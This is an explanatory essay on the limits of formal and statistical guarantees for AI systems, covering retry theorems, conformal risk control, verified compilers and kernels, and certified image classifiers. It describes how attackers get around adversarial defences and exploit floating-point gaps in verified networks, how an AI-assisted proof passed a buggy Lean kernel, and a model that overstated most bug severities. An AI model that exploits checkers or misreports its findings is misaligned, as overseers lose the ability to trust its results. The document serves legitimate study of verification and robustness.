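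A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four stages take 4/δ, or 8 attempts when δ = 0.5. For any δ above zero, the process finishes with probability 1.

Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 simulated trials in which every run reached verification and the averages matched the formula. For each of nine values of δ, a program drew random waiting times from the distribution that the theorem assumes and added them up. The simulations confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about language models. Dantas and colleagues leave tests on real models to future work.

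The theorem is wrong to bound the chance of needing more than k attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)^k. For δ = 0.5, the paper's formula gives a constant of at most 8 under the usual matrix norms, so the chance of needing more than ten attempts should be below 0.8 per cent. The true chance is 176/1,024, or 17 per cent, the same as the chance of getting fewer than four heads in ten coin tosses. In the paper's simulation, the 99th percentile is 17 attempts. The chance of a long run does fall almost exponentially, but an engineer who used the published formula to set a time limit would cut off far more runs than intended.

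The more serious problem is the use of a single value for δ. Dantas and colleagues list published success rates from 0.36 to 0.88 as typical values of δ. One of these, 0.479, is the share of theorems that Baldur, a system that writes proofs, proved on the first attempt. A system that always proved the same 48 per cent of theorems and never proved the others would have almost the same score, but it would retry forever on the theorems it couldn't prove.

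Suppose half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.01. Using the average δ of 0.455 gives an estimate of 8.8 attempts per task. But the easy tasks take about 4.4 attempts and the hard ones 400, so the true mean is about 202. If even one task in a hundred had δ = 0, the mean would be infinite.

Engineers can check their logs for a success rate that falls over repeated attempts, which shows that one constant δ doesn't describe the tasks. In the mixed example, 45.5 per cent of first attempts at the first stage succeed, but only about 1 per cent of fourth attempts do, because nearly all the tasks that fail three times are hard ones.

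The theorem doesn't need a constant success rate if the chance of success on a given task never drops below some positive number p, whatever has happened before. The mean is then at most 4/p. But such a minimum is hard to establish for a task that nobody has solved. By the 3/n rule, even after 300 failures in a row, we can't distinguish a success rate just under 1 per cent from zero.

Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that δ may change, for example as a long conversation fills the model's context window. They interpret their constant as an average capability and propose monitoring the recent success rate. If that rate falls below 0.3, the system would clear the context or make the model's sampling more random. They describe the result as a series of periods, each with its own constant rate, and plan to study correlations between stages.

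A context reset brings the system closer to the theorem's assumptions. If the same model receives the same prompt in a clean context each time, its attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. But resetting discards the information from the verifier's error messages, and it doesn't help with tasks the model rarely solves from a clean start. Dantas and colleagues did not test resets.

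### Certifying an error rate while the model changes

A system that is allowed to decline to answer can have a guarantee that rests on weaker assumptions. In conformal risk control, an operator grades the system's answers to a set of calibration cases and picks a confidence threshold that keeps the error rate within a chosen limit α. The system releases only the answers that pass the threshold. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and later cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Updating the model usually breaks this assumption.

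Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, replace it with a method that keeps testing thresholds as the model changes. Their example is a hospital that fine-tunes a medical model every week and may release answers that fail an automatic check at most 5 per cent of the time. The system samples several answers to each question and measures confidence by how much they agree.

For each of 15 candidate thresholds, the method keeps an imaginary bankroll that starts at 1 and bets that the threshold is safe. Take α = 0.2 and a stake of 0.5. Each correct answer that passes the threshold multiplies the bankroll by 1.1, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.6. At an error rate of exactly 20 per cent, the average factor is

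0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.

If a threshold's error rate is above the limit, its bankroll shrinks on average with each answer. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a bankroll, starting at 1, ever reaches 300 is at most 1 in 300. If the method certifies a threshold only when its bankroll reaches 300, the chance of falsely certifying any of the 15 thresholds is at most 5 per cent. A threshold with no errors would need 60 correct answers to be certified.

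This makes the method anytime-valid, meaning that its error probability covers all times together, so the operator can check the results as often as she likes and stop whenever she wants.

An update could still make a certified threshold unsafe, so the operator also has to declare a drift allowance. The main theorem then says that, at all times,

error rate among released answers ≤ α + average drift allowance + slack.

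The slack shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of released answers. If the theorem's unspecified constants equal 1, the slack is about 7 percentage points after 1,000 answers, which is more than the hospital's whole budget. The bound's stated confidence is only 80 per cent at the setting used in the main experiments. The bound also requires that stricter thresholds never have higher error rates and that the declared drift be at least as large as the real drift.

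In one experiment, Khosravi and Huo gave a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters 100 problems at a time and fine-tuned it on its correct solutions between batches. The 800 rounds they report are 800 problems in eight batches, so the data reflect only seven updates. Accuracy per batch ranged from 40 to 56 per cent. The loosest safe threshold became stricter three times, and they estimated the total drift at about 0.40.

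They nevertheless set the drift allowance to zero and report that this was enough in all their live tests. Their formula for the allowance adds up the drift since the last restart, which gives 0.40 for this run. With a budget of 0.40, the theorem would then limit the error rate to 0.80 plus slack, but releasing every answer produced an error rate of only 0.51. Restarting after each update would reduce the drift in each period, but they estimate that certifying thresholds again after a restart takes 100 to 400 rounds, and the updates were only 100 rounds apart. The support for this run's low error rate is therefore mostly experimental.

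These assumptions come with practical checks, unlike a bound on the error of free text. Khosravi and Huo recommend tracking how well the confidence scores predict errors, and considering an early restart if the scores' accuracy worsens by more than 20 per cent.

The method is also useful only when the check comes after the answer has to go out, or is impractical to run every time. In one of Khosravi and Huo's mathematics tests, checking an answer took 59 microseconds, so an operator could check first and release only the answers that pass. For checks that are impractical to run every time, they offer a version that checks a random sample. When it checked one answer in ten, certification took about ten times as long, and they counted violations in 6 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 when it checked every answer.

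### Tests against heuristic methods

A common heuristic is to use a fixed confidence threshold. Khosravi and Huo compared this with their method on the 800 mathematics answers. They joined five shuffled copies of the answers into a stream of 4,000, and repeated this 20 times.

| Budget and method | Answers released | Final error rate | Highest running error rate | Runs counted as violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
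| 40%, Khosravi and Huo | 53.3% | 32.2% | 57.7% | 0 of 20 |
| 40%, fixed threshold | 63.5% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 12 of 20 |
| 20%, Khosravi and Huo | 4.3% | 9.4% | 22.5% | 0 of 20 |
| 20%, fixed threshold | 42.8% | 22.8% | 38.3% | 19 of 20 |

At the 40 per cent budget, the fixed threshold arguably did as well as the certified method. It released more answers, finished within budget and had a lower peak. Khosravi and Huo don't count their own method's peak of 57.7 per cent as a violation because they allow for the theorem's slack. The fixed threshold's 12 violations, with a peak of 44.4 per cent, are then hard to explain unless the two methods had different allowances. At the 20 per cent budget, the fixed threshold finished over the limit, while the certified method stayed well within it by withholding almost 96 per cent of the answers. Shuffling also mixes answers from before and after each update,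 which removes much of the drift that the live run was meant to include.

A separate test with deliberately difficult orderings gives stronger evidence for the certified method. It had no violations in the 16 settings tested, while the fixed threshold had violations in 14. The drawback was that the certified method released nothing in nine of the 16.

Chen and colleagues tested reflection prompts more directly, comparing agents that kept every note with agents that filtered them.

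| Method | Harmful notes accepted | Helpful notes accepted | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection | – | – | 0.65 |
| Keep every note | 100% | 100% | 0.42 |
| Text-only filter | 34.5% | 72.8% | 0.28 |
| Filter with outside tests | 6.2% | 85.4% | 0.14 |

Even unfiltered reflection helped here, and the text-only filter helped more, despite the impossibility theorem. Outside tests halved the remaining error, but the tests have to be reliable. With one run of a noisy test, the filter accepted 28.4 per cent of the changes that made things worse. Averaging five runs cut this to 6.8 per cent.

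On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the ranking was different. With the same language model and budget, two cooperating agents that kept every note fixed 58.4 per cent of 500 bugs, while two that used outside tests to filter their notes fixed 72.2 per cent. A single agent without shared memory had scored 70.8 per cent on the public leaderboard. That wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that sharing unfiltered notes can be worse than sharing none. In a controlled comparison that used another language model, the filtered system scored 71.4 per cent and the single agent scored 68.2 per cent.

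According to Chen and colleagues, the repository's test harness both supplied the filter's evidence and determined the final score. If the filter could use the same tests that determined the score, the filtered agent had help that a developer fixing a new bug would lack. The gap of nearly 14 points between the filtered and unfiltered agents may therefore overstate the filter's benefit in ordinary use.

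Proofs can also guide heuristic search without guaranteeing how well the result performs. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for better ways to shrink the working memory of other language models. Their system writes an existing algorithm as a proof, changes one assumption, and benchmarks the new algorithm once Lean accepts the revised proof. They compared it with OpenEvolve and AIDE, which edit code and keep what scores well. Each method could benchmark ten algorithms per search. Over three searches, the proof-based system averaged 0.4 points below OpenEvolve and 0.8 above AIDE. Its results varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points against 1.39 for OpenEvolve and 4.09 for AIDE, but three searches are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

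## Whether the proof covers the running program

When Lean accepts a proof about an algorithm, or alpha-beta-CROWN proves a bound on a neural network, the result applies to a mathematical object. People run a program that implements that object. The program calculates with rounded numbers and depends on a compiler, an operating system and a chip. Engineers have closed much of this implementation gap for ordinary software, where proofs have the longest record, but much less of it for neural networks.

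### Arithmetic that depends on order

A double-precision number has 53 binary digits. Just above 2^53, which is about 9 quadrillion, that leaves room only for even numbers, so a computer that adds 1 to 2^53 has to round, and under the usual rule it gets 2^53 back. As a result,

(2^53 + 1) − 2^53 = 0, but (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 = 1.

A calculation's result can also depend on its precision. In single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, but in double precision it gives 1.

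The computation in a neural network consists largely of long sums, because each artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs. Graphics chips split these sums among many processors and can combine the pieces in a different order from one run to the next. There are three ways to add three numbers two at a time, and more than 34 million ways to add ten.

In an ordinary network, the results usually differ only in the last few digits. A stabilising controller can tolerate this difference as a very small disturbance. In the cubic system, with a disturbance bound of 0.000001, the proof still covers almost every starting state between −1 and 1, and the state ends up within about a millionth of the target.

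A classifier is more exposed to numerical error, because it picks the class with the highest score and a tiny error can reverse a near-tie. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases in networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. They adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier could only just certify it, so that a further change of less than one part in ten million would have lost the certificate. They then found images within the certified radius that the running network misclassified, although the verifier had ruled this out. They found such images for each of several ways in which PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, carries out the same calculation.

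These images lie at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so the result doesn't mean that certified classifiers often fail on ordinary images. But an attacker who can choose the image can search for ones like these.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Some verifiers already allow for the rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that this does not ensure the verifier's bounds hold for the deployed program. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network computed with exact real numbers, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed program, with the precision and order of operations it uses.

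A bound proved for exact arithmetic can fail for the running program even when the program only adds three numbers. Suppose an interval-based verifier adds 2^53, −2^53 and 1 in that order. The large numbers cancel, and it reports lower and upper bounds of 1, which is correct for exact arithmetic. If the chip adds 2^53 and 1 first, double-precision rounding drops the 1, and the program returns 0, which is outside those bounds.

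Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers that are sound in theory. The methods they examined include interval arithmetic and symbolic techniques that produce tighter bounds. For the tests, they built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic used to run them. Every verifier failed to bound the deployed versions of these networks correctly, so none was sound in practice. They also showed that the deployed network's behaviour can differ arbitrarily from that of the network in the proof.

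Szász and colleagues designed the networks to mislead verifiers, and they demonstrated the problem only on a small image classifier. They give no reason to think that a network trained in good faith would contain a hidden second behaviour.

If the program always performs its operations in the same known order, the verifier can follow that order at the same precision, rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. In the example, 2^53 + 1 lies between 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, so the final result lies between 0 and 2. This interval is looser, but it contains the 0 that the chip returns. If the order varies at random, the verifier has to allow for every order that might occur. Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computation, and they know of no existing method that does it, although some developers have claimed that theirs does. Another option is to run the network in fixed-point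 arithmetic, where engineers can bound the rounding error.

Testing the deployed program partly avoids the problem, because the test uses the same arithmetic that the program uses. But a network that fails on one type of chip could pass every test on another.

The result matters most to someone who accepts a network from a stranger because it comes with a certificate. If the proof covers only the idealised network, a hostile supplier can exploit the differences between that network and the running program, so the recipient still has to ask where the network came from.

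### Where bugs turn up in verified software

Ordinary programs work mostly with integers and bytes, which computers handle exactly, so a proof can describe what the machine does without idealising the arithmetic. The best-known early example of a program with such a proof is CompCert, a C compiler. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in large-scale software verification.

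In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside conventional compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently mistranslated some valid programs.

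CompCert's mistranslations came from outside the proved part. Some arose in an early stage of the compiler that had no proof. Others came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of numbers in an instruction, so CompCert could produce instructions the processor didn't have. After the developers fixed these bugs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no program that CompCert translated wrongly. Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the proved middle stages, where all the other compilers they tested had them.

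Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues did something similar for distributed systems, in which several computers have to agree on shared data even when some of them crash. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they report 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Eleven of the 16 were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although protocol mistakes are easy to make and hard to find by testing.

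Both studies relied on testing and code review, so they can't show that the proved parts contain no faults. Still, the testers searched hard and found many bugs elsewhere but none in the proved parts. This is some of the best evidence against the view of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that such proofs could not affect anyone's confidence in a program. In the terms of the risk formula, the proved properties held when the assumptions did, and the failures came from false assumptions, which suggests that the remaining risk is in the assumptions.

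### Proofs about compiled code

One response is to prove properties of the compiled machine code, as Anthropic and Theorem did for their 123 libraries in October 2026. This removes both the compiler and the description of the programming language from the trusted base.

The work began with OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs open-source libraries on many generated inputs to try to make them crash. The theorems describe the small programs that OSS-Fuzz uses as tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude took a few weeks to prove that 239 of these programs end normally on every input under 64 MB, with no memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).

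The theorem assumes a machine with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and an operating system that behaves like the project's mathematical description of Linux. The program runs as a single thread and is statically linked, meaning that one file contains all the library code it needs.

The attempts at proof also exposed bugs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions hundreds that OSS-Fuzz had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude wrote fixes for them, so some of the theorems are about repaired code and don't cover old copies that are still installed.

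Anthropic acknowledges a wider gap. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V, and link them dynamically, so that the program loads shared code already on the computer. That code usually includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, whereas the proofs use a simpler one called musl. The theorem doesn't carry over to a different processor, C library and linking method, but it is still decent evidence, because a memory error in the library's own source code would probably have blocked the proof on RISC-V too, unless the error appears only with the other compiler or C library.

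Another group is trying to prove results for the x86 machines people own. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why this is harder. Before it reaches its own code, even a trivial program that uses glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as one that uses musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function in musl takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps. The glibc version the project had to analyse takes 316 with 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it for speed on recent processors.

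The group's first published proof follows one small program from launch to exit. Leip describes several of its assumptions:

- the processor matches the one in the group's own development machine;
- the operating system never refuses the program's requests for memory;
- nothing outside the program interferes with it.

The processor has to match because glibc chooses versions of its functions to suit the chip, so a different chip might run code that the proof doesn't cover. The theorem also allows the program to get stuck or crash during start-up, and guarantees a particular ending only for runs that reach the program's main function. Leip presents the result as a research preview, which seems right. The result shows that such proofs are possible on x86, but most people's computers don't satisfy its assumptions.

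Google DeepMind has proved a more complex property than the absence of crashes. In November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that its AlphaProof Code agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean. As with the libraries, the proof applies to a test program rather than the product. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), that program covers one-to-one sessions and messages but not all of Signal's library.

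### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Nobody can read three million lines of proof, so confidence in these results depends on the checker. In December 2025, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI systems writing nonsense are not a concern, because the checker is a small piece of verified code and it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. Lean's kernel was not verified at the time, and someone got an invalid proof past it within eight months.

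The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that starts with a positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

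The proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, explains what went wrong. Lean lets users define types of data, such as lists and trees, by stating how to build them. When one such definition appears inside another, the kernel constructs an auxiliary type to handle it. Some parameters could drop out of the auxiliary type, and the kernel then never checked them. A malformed expression in one of those parameters could lead the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the same method could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture as easily as its negation.

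Nanoda did check those parameters, but an unrelated bug in how it handled a different kind of expression made it wrongly accept the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected. The bug had been public for about a week, and the current version of nanoda already contained a fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

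The episode weakens one reason for trusting kernels, which is that many people use them and would notice a fault. Someone could reach this bug only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions and would have caught the error. Mathematicians have no reason to do that, so years of honest use would not have exposed the bug. But an AI system that gains something whenever the kernel accepts a proof has a reason to try inputs that honest users never would.

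Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames soundness bugs on the size of the kernel. Paulson, who originally developed the proof assistant Isabelle, would rather build complicated definitions outside the kernel, from a few simple axioms, so that a mistake in them can't produce a contradiction. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but far fewer than some other systems.

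Paulson also doubts that a second checker is worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to a counterexample. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them.

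A second checker therefore helps, but how much depends on how different it is. Suppose each of two checkers has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both checkers have one is 1 in 100. Independence is a strong assumption, though. A third checker, lean4lean, also had the July bug because its treatment of these definitions was ported from the official code, so running it would have added no protection against it.

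### Kernels with their own proofs

By October, Lean's developers had made a more ambitious repair by adding two new kernels that come with proofs (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Users can now run a single command to recheck their work with all the kernels in the table.

| Kernel | Language | Evidence that it is sound | A remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Long use, recent repairs | No proof |
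| nanoda | Rust | Independent design | No proof |
| lean4lean | Lean | Unfinished proof | Closely follows the official kernel |
| con-leche | Lean | Proof of consistency | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| con-ron | Rust | Proof that it follows con-leche's method | The Rust compiler and runtime |

Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction can't have a model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes like July's, at least in the code that the theorem describes.

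The proof still assumes that set theory is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and few mathematicians worry about this one.

The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which makes the argument slightly circular. A bug in the official kernel could have made it accept a false theorem about the new one. This seems unlikely to have happened by accident, since the proof would have had to trigger the bug, and a person supervised the work. The possibility is harder to dismiss for someone who distrusts the AI system that wrote the proof.

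Con-leche also runs as a compiled program, and its theorem doesn't cover the compiler or the runtime, including the code for very large integers. The checker therefore has an implementation gap of its own. To address this, the developers translated con-leche into Rust as con-ron, with a proof that con-ron follows con-leche's method. The Lean and Rust compilers are unlikely to share exactly the same error, so a proof that both checkers accept has probably not exploited an error in either compiler. However, the checkers share a mathematical design and usually run on the same processor, so a flaw in the design or the processor could affect both.

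This protection takes little computing time for projects of moderate size. Con-leche checks Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds, and executes about 31 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel. But AI systems now write proofs many times longer. One recent project exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura concedes that the present way of using outside kernels doesn't scale that far. For now, the proofs that people are least able to inspect may also be the hardest to check independently. No kernel, verified or not, can check whether a formal statement faithfully translates the claim people care about.

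### Bug reports against proofs

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the software engineer Alperen Keles argues that the trusted components behind a formal proof give testing an advantage. A bug report names an input on which the program fails, so anyone can check it by running the program on that input. A formal proof makes a claim about every input. No one has to read the proof, but someone has to examine the definitions, the description of the machine and the checker, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the result.

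Keles approves of verifying compiled code because it leaves fewer things to trust, but he points out that we must still trust descriptions of the processor and of Linux. He also worries about the volume of verified software. When verification took years, researchers staked their reputations on it, and others reviewed and built on the results. AI systems now produce verified software far faster than anyone can review it in that way. He wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have proved and what the proofs depend on.

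Much of the record supports him. The bugs in CompCert and in the three distributed systems came from the components he lists. The Lean bug is an even clearer example. Two checkers accepted a false theorem, and the evidence that persuaded everyone was a short file anyone could run.

A bug report is easy to check only if the failure is easy to recognise. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. They concentrated on memory corruption because a crash or a standard tool will confirm it. Logic errors, which leave the program running, are harder to confirm. Even for memory corruption, Anthropic's security researchers initially validated each finding by hand, and they had to bring in outside help as the number grew. They also note that reports of nonexistent bugs are an increasing burden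 on open-source maintainers.

The backlog has since grown. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes many findings that no person has examined. In one group of 27, the model got the severity of 14 wrong, overstating it for 13. Someone who worked through the list in the model's order would have started with the wrong bugs. Keles's worry about the volume of proofs therefore applies to bug reports too.

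Large numbers of proofs may even be easier to handle than large numbers of bug reports, because each bug report needs its own investigation. As Leip points out, people can examine a checker and a description of a processor once and then rely on them for every later proof, though they still need to review each new specification.

The two kinds of evidence often come from the same work. In the library project, Claude's attempts to prove the absence of bugs produced hundreds of bug reports, in code that OSS-Fuzz had already tested heavily. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a smaller case. An Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal description of one of the company's own software kits, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet a way to establish whether the code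 is correct.

Keles is right that an outsider with an hour can confirm a crash but can't audit a mathematical description of Linux. That is a reason to test the trusted base, where tests can find bugs that a proof will miss. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the unproved parts of verified distributed systems. It could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

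## Whether the proved property is the one people need

A proof can cover the running program and still establish a property other than the one people need. Image classification shows this well because heuristic and certified defences have competed there directly. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong, often an image that looks unchanged to a person. Certified defences prove that no alteration below a certain size changes the classifier's answer. But users need the answer to be right, and attackers can choose alterations that the theorem doesn't cover.

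### Defences that later attacks broke

An attacker who has a copy of the network can compute the gradient of its error with respect to the image, which shows how to change each pixel to make the error larger. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in that direction and repeats, keeping the total change within a set limit. Many early defences worked by making this gradient useless to the attacker.

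Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before the network receives it. Brightnesses of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient stalls, although a change to 0.46 might have fooled the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how to get around such defences. The attacker runs the image through the rounding step as usual but computes the gradient as if that step did nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for enough steps still leads to an adversarial example.

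*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing accuracy to zero for four of the seven. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Carlini and Wagner had already evaded all ten detection methods they tested, in 2017.

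Developers responded by testing their defences harder. In 2017 almost none tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then got past all thirteen of the recent defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, which makes it hard for a developer to know when to stop testing.

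The three studies together defeated or seriously weakened 30 of 32 defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample isn't random. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt a new heuristic defence until a skilled attacker has spent time trying to break it.

The two defences that held up in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples they find. The stronger one kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. Tramèr and colleagues found that many later defences that extended adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone.

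Adversarial training scales poorly to large networks, protects mainly against the kind of alteration used in training, and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. For deployed systems that handle both language and images, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines scalability, guarantees and practical robustness.

### Randomized smoothing

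Certified defences are an attempt to end this cycle. Interval bounds become useless on large networks, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a vote instead of a single run of the network. The method has four steps:

1. Add random noise to every colour value in the image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The values run from 0 to 1.
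2. Let the network classify the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise many times and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes, or decline to answer if its lead is too small.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every alteration smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

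Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of the area under a bell curve lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. The size of an alteration is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The proof looks for the worst network that could have produced these votes. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and altering the image by δ moves the whole cloud by |δ|. With two classes, the network that loses the most votes is one with a straight boundary at right angles to the movement. Under that network, the winning class keeps a share of

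Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ|/σ),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a share. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when the runner-up has all the remaining votes. The argument uses nothing about the network except its votes, so it applies to networks of any size.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. In the worst case, an alteration of size 0.5 would cut the winner's share from 99 per cent to 91, one of size 1 would cut it to 63, and one of about 1.16 would produce a tie.

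A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If the attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003 per value, which is roughly three-quarters of one grey level out of 255. If the attacker changes only 100 values, it covers about 30 levels in each. The noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 128 levels, so the network has to recognise objects in very noisy images.

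Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies. They then subtract a margin so that each certificate has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. In the example, the margin lowers R by only about 0.02. But sampling also limits R to about 3.8σ, or 1.9 here, even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds on their hardware.

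The smoothed classifiers were correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs, and at radius 3 on 12 per cent. Larger radii need more noise, which also lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 67 per cent for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44 per cent for the one used at radius 3.

### Certified and measured accuracy side by side

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a given radius. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst alteration of that size. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because someone may find a better attack. Measuring both on the same classifier with the same alterations would bracket the true figure, but current benchmarks rarely do this.

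RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest known attacks, where the attacker may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 levels. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) certifies one family of networks by randomized smoothing with the ℓ2 norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes. The table gives the best result from each. The third column shows how far the attacker could move each value if all of them changed by the same amount.

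| Benchmark and data | Limit on the alteration | Grey levels per value | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 8 levels in each value | 8 | Best known attack | 73.7% |
| RobustBench, CIFAR-100 | 8 levels in each value | 8 | Best known attack | 42.7% |
| *KAN-Robust-Bench*, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 size of 8/255 | 0.14 | Certificate | 79.8% |
| *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing*, CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 size of 3 | 0.25 | Certificate | 76.1% |

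The certified classifiers score higher on CIFAR-10, but against much smaller alterations. The first and third rows both use 8/255, but in the first row the attacker may change every value by that much, while in the third it limits the ℓ2 size of the whole change, so an attacker who changes one value by that much cannot change any others. A certificate covering everything allowed in the first row would need an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74, which is 55 times as large.

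The last row also needs care because the new method relies on an approximation. The best earlier method in the same comparison had a certified accuracy of 29.2 per cent at that radius. The new method avoids most of the sampling by treating the network as linear near each image and calculating how the noise spreads through it. Real networks aren't linear, so the result is a guarantee only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

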